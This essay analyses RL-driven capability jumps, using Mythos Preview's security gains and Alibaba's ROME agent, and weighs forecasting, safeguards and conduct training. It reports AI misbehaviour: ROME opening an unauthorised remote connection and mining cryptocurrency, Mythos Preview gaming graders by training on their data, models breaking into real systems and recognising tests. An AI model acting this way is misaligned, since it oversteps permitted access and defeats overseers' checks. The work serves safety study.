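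AISI tested both checkpoints. The earlier one completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45% on The Last Ones, the newer one would still finish at least three successes ahead about 13% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower and the other benchmarks make it more likely that the difference is real.

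AISI concludes that capability can jump notably without a new model release. Two checkpoints of the same model are also the closest thing outsiders have to a before-and-after test of Mythos Preview. The comparison would be good evidence of what caused the jump if outsiders knew what training took place between the checkpoints, but they don't. Anthropic mentions later training that reduced unwanted actions, but this does not establish what raised the security scores.

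### How far ahead of trend

To measure the gain, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. The April checkpoint was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so the trend would have reached its score in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The two intervals overlap, but both leads are measured from the same line, so an error in the line would shift both in the same direction.

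Much of the lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated attacks and SCONE-bench, which measures how well models can steal simulated money from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). These four tests mostly measure skill at exploiting flaws, so the 7-month estimate applies mainly to that skill.

The size of the lead depends heavily on the measure. On 12 recent smart contracts, Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could take $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. But the amount that Anthropic's models could take had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, and at that rate it grows by 75% in about 17 days. Money is also an erratic measure of skill, because one valuable contract can change the total. Much of the gap arose because only Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts.

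AISI uses a different scale, the length, in human expert time, of the security tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate is fairly stable, since leaving out any single model changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded this trend.

AISI could not measure by how much, because its test had too few difficult tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six and GPT-5.5 completed the same five, even though AISI limited both to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI did not know whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

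Comparing results that are far apart in time can make the jump look larger than it was. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level security exercises, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025. But other models had been improving on them throughout that year, and AISI describes the result as continued improvement. AISI found a significant advance only in the simulated attacks, where many steps must succeed in order.

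### Finding flaws is harder to judge

Epoch AI found no benchmark for detecting flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish the best models, so it counted the flaws that companies reported. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

Spending on the search rose at the same time, since Anthropic had promised Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in credits for its models. More attempts can produce a similar rise without a better model. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found new flaws in 5% of software projects with one attempt per project and in more than 33% with 30. That is a larger proportional increase than the one in the companies' reports.

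Individual discoveries are impressive but have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found it during a search of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000. The older model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested software, and someone would have to run the same search with it to tell whether it would have found this one too.

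Evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests a smaller advance. Its maintainers had reportedly checked the code with several AI tools before. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE also says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

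In the most useful comparison, Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at the third, and none at the top level, where the attacker takes complete control. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and ten at the top. The test measures finding and exploiting flaws together, but its results fit Epoch AI's conclusion that the evidence of a jump is strong for exploiting flaws and weaker for finding them. Epoch AI suspects that the main improvement in finding flaws was fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

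### Faster progress in general capability

Anthropic also measured whether its models' general capability was rising faster. It used AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its statistical method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, where a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The method doesn't require testing every model on every benchmark.

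To calculate the slope ratio, Anthropic plots AECI scores against time for each of its models that set a new high. It chooses one model as the breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier slope. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and obtained ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

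The choice of breakpoint matters this much because so few models come after it. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each scores 3 points more than the last until the newest, which scores 9 points more. The earlier slope is 1 point a month. If the breakpoint is the model just before the newest, the later line rises 9 points in three months, so the ratio of the slopes is 3. Moving the breakpoint back by one release lowers the ratio to 2, and moving it back by two lowers it to 1.6, although the newest model is six months ahead of the earlier trend in every case.

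Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it precisely. Anthropic estimated the error by repeating the calculation 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars were large. The company considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. All three ratios are above 1, so the gain was probably above the earlier trend, but they give little indication of how far above.

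A better harness can also be mistaken for a better model. In a test of making code run faster, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup and Opus 4.6 a 190-fold speedup, both with the standard harness. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. In two other tests in the same set, Mythos Preview cheated in ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these evaluations. For example, it found the data that the grader would use and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded runs with such problems from the final scores.

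### Rival explanations for the security gain

Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the model's security skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and add that the same improvements make it better at fixing flaws.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have trained the model by RL on attack tasks. This is conjecture, because outsiders cannot see which tasks the company used, but such training would be practical. A program can assign the reward by checking whether an attack worked, and the model could practise on a huge amount of open-source software. Opus 4.6's rare successes suggest that a similar model would have earned some rewards to learn from at the start. Targeted training would also explain why security skills improved so much more than most others.

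Anthropic has trained models for security skills before. While developing Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it assigned a small team to improve the model's ability to find flaws, repair them and test simulated systems for weaknesses. Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt at each Cybench task than the older Opus 4.1 did with ten. The team deliberately avoided improving advanced exploitation. In an undated job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, Anthropic seeks staff for a cybersecurity RL team. They would design training tasks and deliver their work into the company's main training runs. Anthropic describes the aims as defensive. Neither the Sonnet 4.5 work nor the advertisement shows that Anthropic rewarded Mythos Preview for writing exploits.

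RL could have caused the gain even if, as Anthropic states, the model was not explicitly trained for it. A model that practises repairing flaws has to learn how to trigger them, which is also the first step in exploiting them. RL on ordinary programming might teach much of the rest. The gain meets the cause test if RL produced the ability, even if nobody intended it to.

If every step in AISI's 32-step attack is equally likely to succeed and an attempt ends at the first failure, the averages of 16 completed steps for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview correspond to success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step. Mythos Preview would then have made about half as many errors per step as Opus 4.6. A general improvement might well have this effect, though the scores are only weak evidence of one.

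The Firefox result requires a much larger change. If "several hundred" attempts means about 300, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.7% of them. For an exploit with ten or more independent steps, raising the success rate from 0.7% to 72% requires cutting the error rate per step by a factor of at least 12. It seems more likely that Opus 4.6 lacked one skill that nearly every exploit needed. Similarly, Anthropic suspects that its smaller model Sonnet 4.6 identified the two most promising Firefox flaws but could not turn them into anything usable. Sonnet 4.6 did better once Anthropic removed those two flaws. Targeted RL could supply a missing skill, but so could more or better pretraining, since abilities can appear abruptly there too.

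Anthropic explains the gain in general capability differently, crediting specific research advances made by people. It does not disclose these advances because the details are sensitive, although it gave outside reviewers more information. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so it interviewed the researchers involved to find out whether earlier models had driven the gain. It concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It is unclear from this explanation whether the advances concerned pretraining, RL or something else.

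Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by comparing the exploit success rates of the base model, the last checkpoint saved before any security training, and the finished model. The tests would use the same harness and make hundreds of attempts per flaw. The base model would first need a little fine-tuning to use the tools. If it then solved many of the tasks at pass@1000, RL mainly made an existing ability reliable. If success stayed near zero until security training began and then rose, targeted RL would be the likely cause. A list of the RL tasks would show whether any of them rewarded exploits.

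A second training run from the same base model without any security tasks would most clearly show whether targeted RL caused Mythos Preview's gain, but it would be very expensive. Outsiders could more cheaply train an older open model on security tasks with RL. If that model approached Mythos Preview's scores, this would show that targeted RL can produce such a gain, but not that Anthropic had used it.

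### What Anthropic expected

Anthropic warned of rapid progress before April 2026 but gave no numbers. In October 2025, it wrote that progress in AI and security "could become quite fast". In March 2026, it described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and thought the gap was unlikely to last very long. But its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the writers may already have known about the improvement.

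Nobody can calculate how far the result departed from those statements, because neither gives a score or a date. AISI's February trend does have numbers, and Mythos Preview exceeded it, but AISI is an outside organisation and does not treat the trend as a prediction. Anthropic says that early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities, so its staff had some warning before they finished the model. There is no public record of what they expected before training began. The gain was therefore above outside trends, but the evidence that it surprised the designers is weak, since they may have expected the skill even if it was a by-product of training.

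### ROME and the firewall alarm

*Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, an open model for agents that write software and operate computers. The team started from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and continued its pretraining on about 800 billion tokens. About 300 billion of those tokens came from records of stronger models, including Claude, working in simulated environments. The team then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed by RL. During RL, the agent worked on tasks in sandboxes, where it could run commands and see the results.

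Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for digital money. The team treated it as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network rule or an intruder.

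But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, in more than one training run. The team compared the times of the alerts with its records of RL rollouts and found that the unusual traffic consistently coincided with rollouts in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs contained the agent's commands that had started the traffic. In the most striking case, the agent had opened a remote-access connection from a cloud server to an outside address. It had also used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The agent had no instructions to do these things and did not need to do them to complete its tasks.

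The matching times and the recorded commands are strong evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but they don't show why it took those actions. The team's description includes none of the agent's reasoning and mentions neither earnings nor an account to receive them. Claims that the agent wanted to make money or escape its developers therefore add a motive that the team didn't report. The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under RL, which might suggest that they served some purpose, but it doesn't identify one.

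It is also unclear whether RL made the behaviour more likely. If mining had no effect on whether a task succeeded, rollouts with and without it would receive the same reward on average, so training would not systematically favour it. Mining might even have lowered the reward by taking up processing power.

Rare actions can occur by chance in a long training run. An action with a probability of one in 100,000 per rollout would occur about ten times in a million rollouts, even if training never made it more likely. To distinguish chance from reinforcement, the team would need to count how often the behaviour occurred at each stage of RL, because a steady rise would suggest that training had reinforced it. The team reports that the violations had no clear pattern in time, but it gives no counts.

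### A new ability or an unforeseen use of an old one

The team's account of the ROME incident reports no test of the agent's ability before and after RL. Opening a remote connection and starting a mining program are ordinary tasks in server management. Instructions for both are public, and the underlying Qwen3 model had probably seen many of them in pretraining. The team also does not describe the agent getting past any barrier. If the sandbox allowed outgoing connections, the agent may have needed only a few standard commands.

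Researchers could test this by giving a checkpoint from before RL the same tools in a fully isolated environment and asking it directly to open such a connection. If it succeeded, RL had not created the ability. If it failed after many attempts but the finished model succeeded, that would suggest the ability was new. ROME may well have become better at carrying out a long series of commands during training, but it was trained on records of other agents first, so imitation could have taught it that skill before RL began.

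On current evidence, the incident is more likely an unforeseen use of existing skill than a capability jump. The size test cannot be applied because nobody had measured this ability over time. The evidence of surprise is better than for Mythos Preview. The team calls the behaviour unanticipated, and it looked for a configuration error or an intruder before it suspected its own agent. The sandbox software was designed to limit damage from misbehaving agents, so the team had considered the general risk, though apparently not this form of it.

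The team responded by creating tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding job in which altering protected system files looks like a convenient shortcut. It then produced examples of agents completing them safely for fine-tuning and RL. A model trained on these examples may stop opening unauthorised connections but still know how to.

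## Whether jumps can be foreseen and what follows for safety

ROME's developers added training on safe conduct only after a firewall had raised the alarm. An agent that mines cryptocurrency does limited damage, but the same order of events could be disastrous with a more dangerous ability. The safety argument built on capability jumps has four premises:

1. RL can produce a large gain in capability between two evaluations.
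2. Developers cannot reliably foresee such a gain.
3. Developers set their safeguards for the capability they expect.
4. Good conduct that a model learned earlier does not keep pace with its new ability.

If all four claims are true, a model could be capable of serious harm for a time while its developer relied on safeguards meant for a weaker one. There is good evidence that large gains can fall between evaluations and that developers choose safeguards based on the capability they expect. Developers can forecast average performance fairly well, but not the arrival of a particular skill. The claim about conduct is the least settled, and it matters a lot because an unexpected capability is less dangerous in a model that reliably behaves well, although people could still misuse such a model.

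### Gains that fall between evaluations

METR, the organisation that analysed OpenAI's loss figures, also tests new models before their release. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. For the second evaluation, METR had ten business days of access to the model (METR, 2026).

A jump can be over much sooner. In Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters by RL for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor), or about 13.5 GPU-hours per step. At that rate, a rise lasting 100 steps would take about 80 minutes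 on 1,000 processors.

Larger models need more computation per step, but even if an ability took a whole day to develop, that would be short compared with the 84 days between tests. If the rise were equally likely to come on any of those days, a test would have about a 1-in-84 chance of catching the ability half-formed. Testers would nearly always find the ability either absent or complete, and on average they would find it 42 days after it developed.

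Developers test their own models more often. Khatri and colleagues measured performance every 100 steps, and Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training. These tests can miss a gain only if it happens very fast or if they do not measure the ability that improved. The delay matters most when staff already use an unfinished model, as Anthropic's staff did for six weeks before the company announced Mythos Preview.

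Experiments with small models show that RL can cause a jump within a single run. AISI's two checkpoints of Mythos Preview suggest that a large model can also improve markedly between tests, though outsiders don't know what training separated them. It is unclear how often jumps happen in the largest models, because developers rarely publish learning curves for single skills. A stronger release isn't necessarily a jump. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR still considered the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement".

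### Forecasts from early training

One way to forecast RL is to fit a curve to the first part of a run and extend it. Khatri and colleagues use the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent so far and R(C) is the success rate at that point. R₀ is the success rate before training, A is the level at which progress stops, M is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve starts slowly, climbs, and levels off.

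At every test, the model attempted each of 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training collection 16 times. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the average success rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours was accurate up to 45,000. This improves on the usual practice of finishing a run to learn how well the model will perform.

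The forecasts assume that the training method stays the same. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better with a small amount of compute ended up worse with a large amount. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the final level, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Such a change makes the old forecast obsolete, as it does for forecasts of pretraining loss.

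The forecasts also extended the runs by a factor of only two or three, whereas the same paper reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. A curve that predicts the second half of a run may not work for the next generation of models, which will usually also differ in base model and tasks.

A third limitation matters more for sudden skills. Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early results make the fit unstable. But early results may be all a developer has for a skill that is still on its plateau. Suppose a skill follows the formula with R₀ = 0, A = 0.9 and B = 6. If M is 10,000 GPU-hours, the success rate after 1,000 hours is about one in a million. If M is 100,000, it is about one in a trillion. A test of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly show no successes in either case, so the developer could not tell these two curves,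 or many others, apart. Yet after 20,000 hours the model would succeed 89% of the time in the first case and 0.006% of the time in the second.

### Why an average is easier to forecast than a skill

Errors in forecasts of individual skills tend to cancel out in an average. Suppose a test covers 1,000 skills, each of which the model either lacks or has mastered. Halfway through training, the model has a 50% chance of having mastered each skill, independently of the others. The best forecast of the average score is 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The best forecast for any one skill is also 50%, but its standard error is 50 points, because the true value is either 0 or 100%.

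The cancellation depends on the skills emerging independently. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, the standard error of the average rises from 1.6 points to about 16. If they all emerge together once the same missing component is in place, it rises to 50, and the average is as hard to forecast as a single skill.

The average also gives little warning of the skill that matters most, since learning to break out of a sandbox would raise the average by only a tenth of a point. Khatri and colleagues tested problems like those in training, so their results provide no direct evidence about skills that emerge as a by-product. The claim that developers cannot foresee jumps is therefore much stronger for a specific ability than for a model's general level.

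### Looking for rare successes

Developers can sometimes detect an ability before it becomes reliable if they have the model attempt the task a very large number of times. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, the chance of seeing at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
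| 30,000 | 95% |

If an agent succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts on average, a test with 100 attempts will miss the ability about 99% of the time. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one success, a tester needs about three times the average number of attempts per success, or 30,000 in this case. Long tasks make this expensive. If Claude Opus 4.6 made about 300 attempts to exploit Firefox, each cost about $13, and 30,000 would cost about $400,000. A large company could afford that for a few especially dangerous abilities, but hardly for every ability at every checkpoint.

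Checking the results is also difficult. If real successes occur about once in 10,000 attempts, and an automatic grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in 10,000, about half of the apparent successes will be false, so a person would have to examine them.

A rare success shows that an agent could learn an ability, but not when it will succeed often. In the one-skill model of learning from reward, 1/p, where p is the success rate, falls by about 1 per unit of time while success is rare. A developer could in principle measure p at two checkpoints and calculate the remaining wait. For example, if p rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000 over 1,000 units, about 9,000 units remain. But the developer would need about 7 million attempts at each checkpoint to distinguish those two rates with reasonable confidence.

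Training already produces many attempts that can be checked for rare successes. Sun and colleagues' run included about 346,000 attempts during its plateau, so counting every success might have revealed a rising success rate early. Counting works only for abilities that the training tasks exercise and the grader can detect. If an agent learns to write exploits by practising software repair, the training records may contain no exploits to count.

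### Testing checkpoints and looking inside the network

Testing intermediate checkpoints is the most direct way to notice a jump, if the tests are hard enough and cover the right ability. Anthropic ran its automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge on several versions of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score. Trials with human experts take longer, so the company ran those on an earlier version, chosen partly because its automated scores were similar to the finished model's. This is a sensible compromise, but it would fail if a dangerous skill appeared after the earlier version and the automated tests did not measure it.

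Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends, which it calls noisy, and on reports from staff who used the model, which it calls subjective. METR had the same problem with Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities without developing additional hard tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee.

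Measuring changes inside a network may give researchers earlier warning of a jump. In Huang and colleagues' model, Δ measures how well the network looks up instructions. Raising Δ from 0.80 to 0.90 lifts the reward on a 45-step problem only from 0.00004 to 0.009. A developer who could measure Δ directly would see steady progress throughout the plateau in reward.

Knowing what to measure is difficult. Neel Nanda and colleagues found such hidden progress in 2023 in a small network that learned addition with remainders, but they first had to work out how the trained network solved the problem. A developer who wants to forecast a new ability does not yet have a network with that ability to study. A general measure does not require one, but it may not give advance notice. In Elliott and colleagues' experiment with the mouse and cheese, the network's estimated complexity rose at the same time as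 its performance improved.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an "interpretability gap" between what the largest models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Internal measures are a promising line of research, but because of this gap, developers cannot yet count on them to predict when a dangerous skill will appear.

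### Safeguards set for an expected model

Anthropic's safety policy ties precautions to how capable its models are. The company defines thresholds for dangerous abilities, publishes regular reports on the risk from all its models, and must publish a further analysis when a new model is significantly more capable. Under a policy like this, a developer can respond to a jump only after someone has noticed it.

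The early use of Mythos Preview shows that a warning can help, but also that a developer may know little when it has to act. Early signs of strong capability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and staff began using it.

Anthropic later acknowledged that it had found problems in its safety processes after using the model internally. Late in the evaluation, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and overestimating how far it could rely on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Some early versions also took reckless actions. So although the company had foreseen that the model would be unusually strong, it did not know how much risk these versions carried when staff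 started using them.

By the time Anthropic announced the model in April, it had measured the model's security skills and restricted access to it. Safeguards can therefore be in place before a jump in capability reaches the public. But the company notes that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. It made that decision separately, in response to an ability that the policy's formal thresholds did not cover.

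Even without a capability jump, safeguards can also be weaker than a developer believes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier in its automatic filters against chemical and biological misuse. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers would reject, from "very low" to "low".

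That rating rests partly on past experience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of what the company has seen in earlier models. It also argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A jump would weaken both arguments, since earlier models would be a poorer guide to the new one. The report lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and inclinations among the limitations of its analysis.

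Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less faith in the safeguards and the alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

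The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. The company did not remove anything, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. A critical verdict under those conditions is more informative than a favourable one would have been.

When the risk from a model is low partly because it lacks a dangerous capability, a jump can raise that risk sharply. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a 2% chance of being capable of it, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the three are independent, the risk is 0.01%. If a jump raises the chance that the model is capable to 60%, the risk rises 30-fold to 0.3%, even if the other two probabilities stay the same. The new ability might also help the model get past the safeguards, which would raise the risk further.

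Outside review can take longer than the gap between models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned the danger that AI might greatly speed up research, including AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 113 days after that date and two months after publishing its evaluation of a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

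All this evidence comes from one company. It is fairly good evidence that developers base safeguards on the capability they expect, though a developer who notices early signs of a jump can tighten the safeguards before release.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument that an AI system's good behaviour will fall behind its abilities comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that a system's abilities would at some point generalise far beyond its training, so that it mastered fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific practice. He called this the "sharp left turn". He argued that the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would meanwhile prove shallow and fail to generalise.

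His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so in their original surroundings. When humans became able to reason about almost anything, they kept these desires and invented contraception instead of trying to have as many descendants as possible. Their abilities carried over to new situations far better than the "goal" evolution had selected them for.

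Soares also gives a reason to expect this difference in AI. The same general skills help solve many different problems, and a system with false beliefs or bad plans fails in ways that correct it. Nothing in the world similarly corrects a system whose beliefs are accurate but whose aims differ from those of its developers.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, reviewed the debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He connects the sharp left turn with autonomous learning, in which a system develops new ideas, judges which of them make sense, and builds on the ones that do, without anyone supplying the answers. Human science and technology grew this way. Byrnes considers human evolution a poor analogy for AI training, but he does not think this rules out the worry.

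Some researchers argue that good conduct should generalise further than ability. Recognising a good outcome is often easier than bringing one about, and a model motivated to be helpful can apply that motive to situations its developers never considered. Byrnes partly agrees, but he worries that an autonomous learner will also discover options and ways of thinking that did not exist when its developers shaped its motives, and nobody can be sure how the motives will apply to them. For example, training a model never to deceive its users does not settle what it will count as deception once it can influence people in ways nobody has thought of.

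The documented jumps are much narrower than the one Soares describes. Learning to surf on boxes hardly helped the hide-and-seek agents with other tasks, and the model that learned to simulate bouncing balls failed on special cases that needed a different approach. These cases show that ability can rise suddenly, but not that it does so across many fields at once. Even a narrow jump could give a model an ability it hasn't learned to use responsibly, for instance if it learned to exploit software and had never had to decide when to refrain.

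### Which habits training selects

How a jump affects an agent's conduct depends partly on what RL rewards afterwards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure this. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The paper tests the method on real training runs.

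The one-skill model conveys the basic idea. Suppose that a habit appears in a share q of rollouts. Rollouts with the habit earn an average reward of r₁, and the others earn r₀. Under plain policy gradient, the log-odds of the habit change at the rate

q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)

so the habit spreads if it goes with higher reward, whether or not the designers want it.

A new ability can reverse the sign of this rate. Suppose that a model tries to alter the tests that grade its programs in 1% of its rollouts, and that honest rollouts earn 0.5 on average. While the model lacks the skill, its attempts waste effort and earn 0.3. The rate is then about −0.002, and training slowly removes the habit. Once the model learns to alter the tests successfully, those rollouts earn 0.9, the rate becomes about +0.004, and the same training makes the habit more common. The model's earlier good conduct lasted because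 trying to alter the tests earned less than honest work. A capability jump could plausibly undo earlier training in this way, though a grader that gave no reward for altered tests would prevent it.

The framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work on every task. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind earns extra reward in only about 1% of rollouts. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that, can earn extra reward in all of them. The LessWrong post *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a toy model, where the rarer reward-seeking is before RL, the more varied the tasks must be for it to take over. The relationship is roughly a power law.

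Evidence that RL makes real models seek reward is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one RL run and taught them that their grader favored one behavior and their users or developers another. Later versions sided more often with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a similar experiment on the open model Olmo 3 that did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the details of training, so developers would have to test each model for it.

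How strongly RL reinforces a habit also depends on how common the habit is at the start. The factor q(1 − q) is about 16 times as large for a habit that appears in 20% of rollouts as for one that appears in 1%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect. This effect gives developers a reason to make good conduct common before RL begins, because RL will then reinforce it more strongly wherever it earns more reward than the alternatives.

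### How far trained conduct spreads

Even if RL doesn't reward misconduct, good conduct may not extend to situations that training did not cover. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgement of a team that works closely with the models, given in a statement of research priorities.

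OpenAI reported a more encouraging experiment in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote descriptions of fifteen good traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They used a language model to generate realistic conversations that test these traits in twelve fields, along with criteria for grading the answers. They then used the same amount of compute to train two models, one on 5% this material and 95% ordinary RL data, and the other on ordinary RL data alone.

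The model with the added material did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently. The tests covered deception, reward hacking and other kinds of misconduct. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. Deceptive use of tools became rarer, although the added material had not rewarded good conduct in using tools.

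In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including some for reward hacking in programming. When the researchers later trained the model from the twelve-field version to give unsafe medical advice, its behaviour on other tests deteriorated less than the comparison model's. These results are good evidence that good conduct learned through RL can generalise, as bad conduct can, at least when the reward covers conduct.

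Good conduct may be far from a single trait. In the same paper, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11 across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. That is more than chance would produce, but a model that does well on one test may still do badly on another.

Replication has also been uneven. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, obtained similar results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but much weaker ones on other models. They suspect their training material was not good enough for the newer models, and that those models had less room to improve. Lindsey's remark and OpenAI's result are therefore compatible, since conduct training can generalise widely with suitable data but may still often fail to do so in practice.

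Neither of them tests what happens during a capability jump. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two models with the same training budget, so their results show that good conduct carries over to new tasks, but not that it survives a sudden gain in ability. Mythos Preview, which did make a leap in capability, provides a rough test. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had trained by essentially every available measure.

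Anthropic nevertheless rated the overall risk from misalignment higher than for previous models, because rare misconduct does more damage when the model is more skilled. If misconduct becomes half as common but each incident does ten times as much harm, the expected harm is five times as high. To keep expected harm from rising, misconduct has to become rarer at least as fast as the harm per incident grows. During security tests in 2026, later Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic attributed this to the models pursuing the task recklessly after discounting evidence that the systems were real. The incidents combined skill with poor judgement, but they are not evidence that judgement was better before the models became so skilled.

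Tests of how models behave also become harder to trust as models improve. OpenAI found that after RL aimed at improving capabilities, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and graders that researchers could not tell whether it believed it was in an alignment evaluation. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. Good scores may therefore partly reflect that a model recognized the test.

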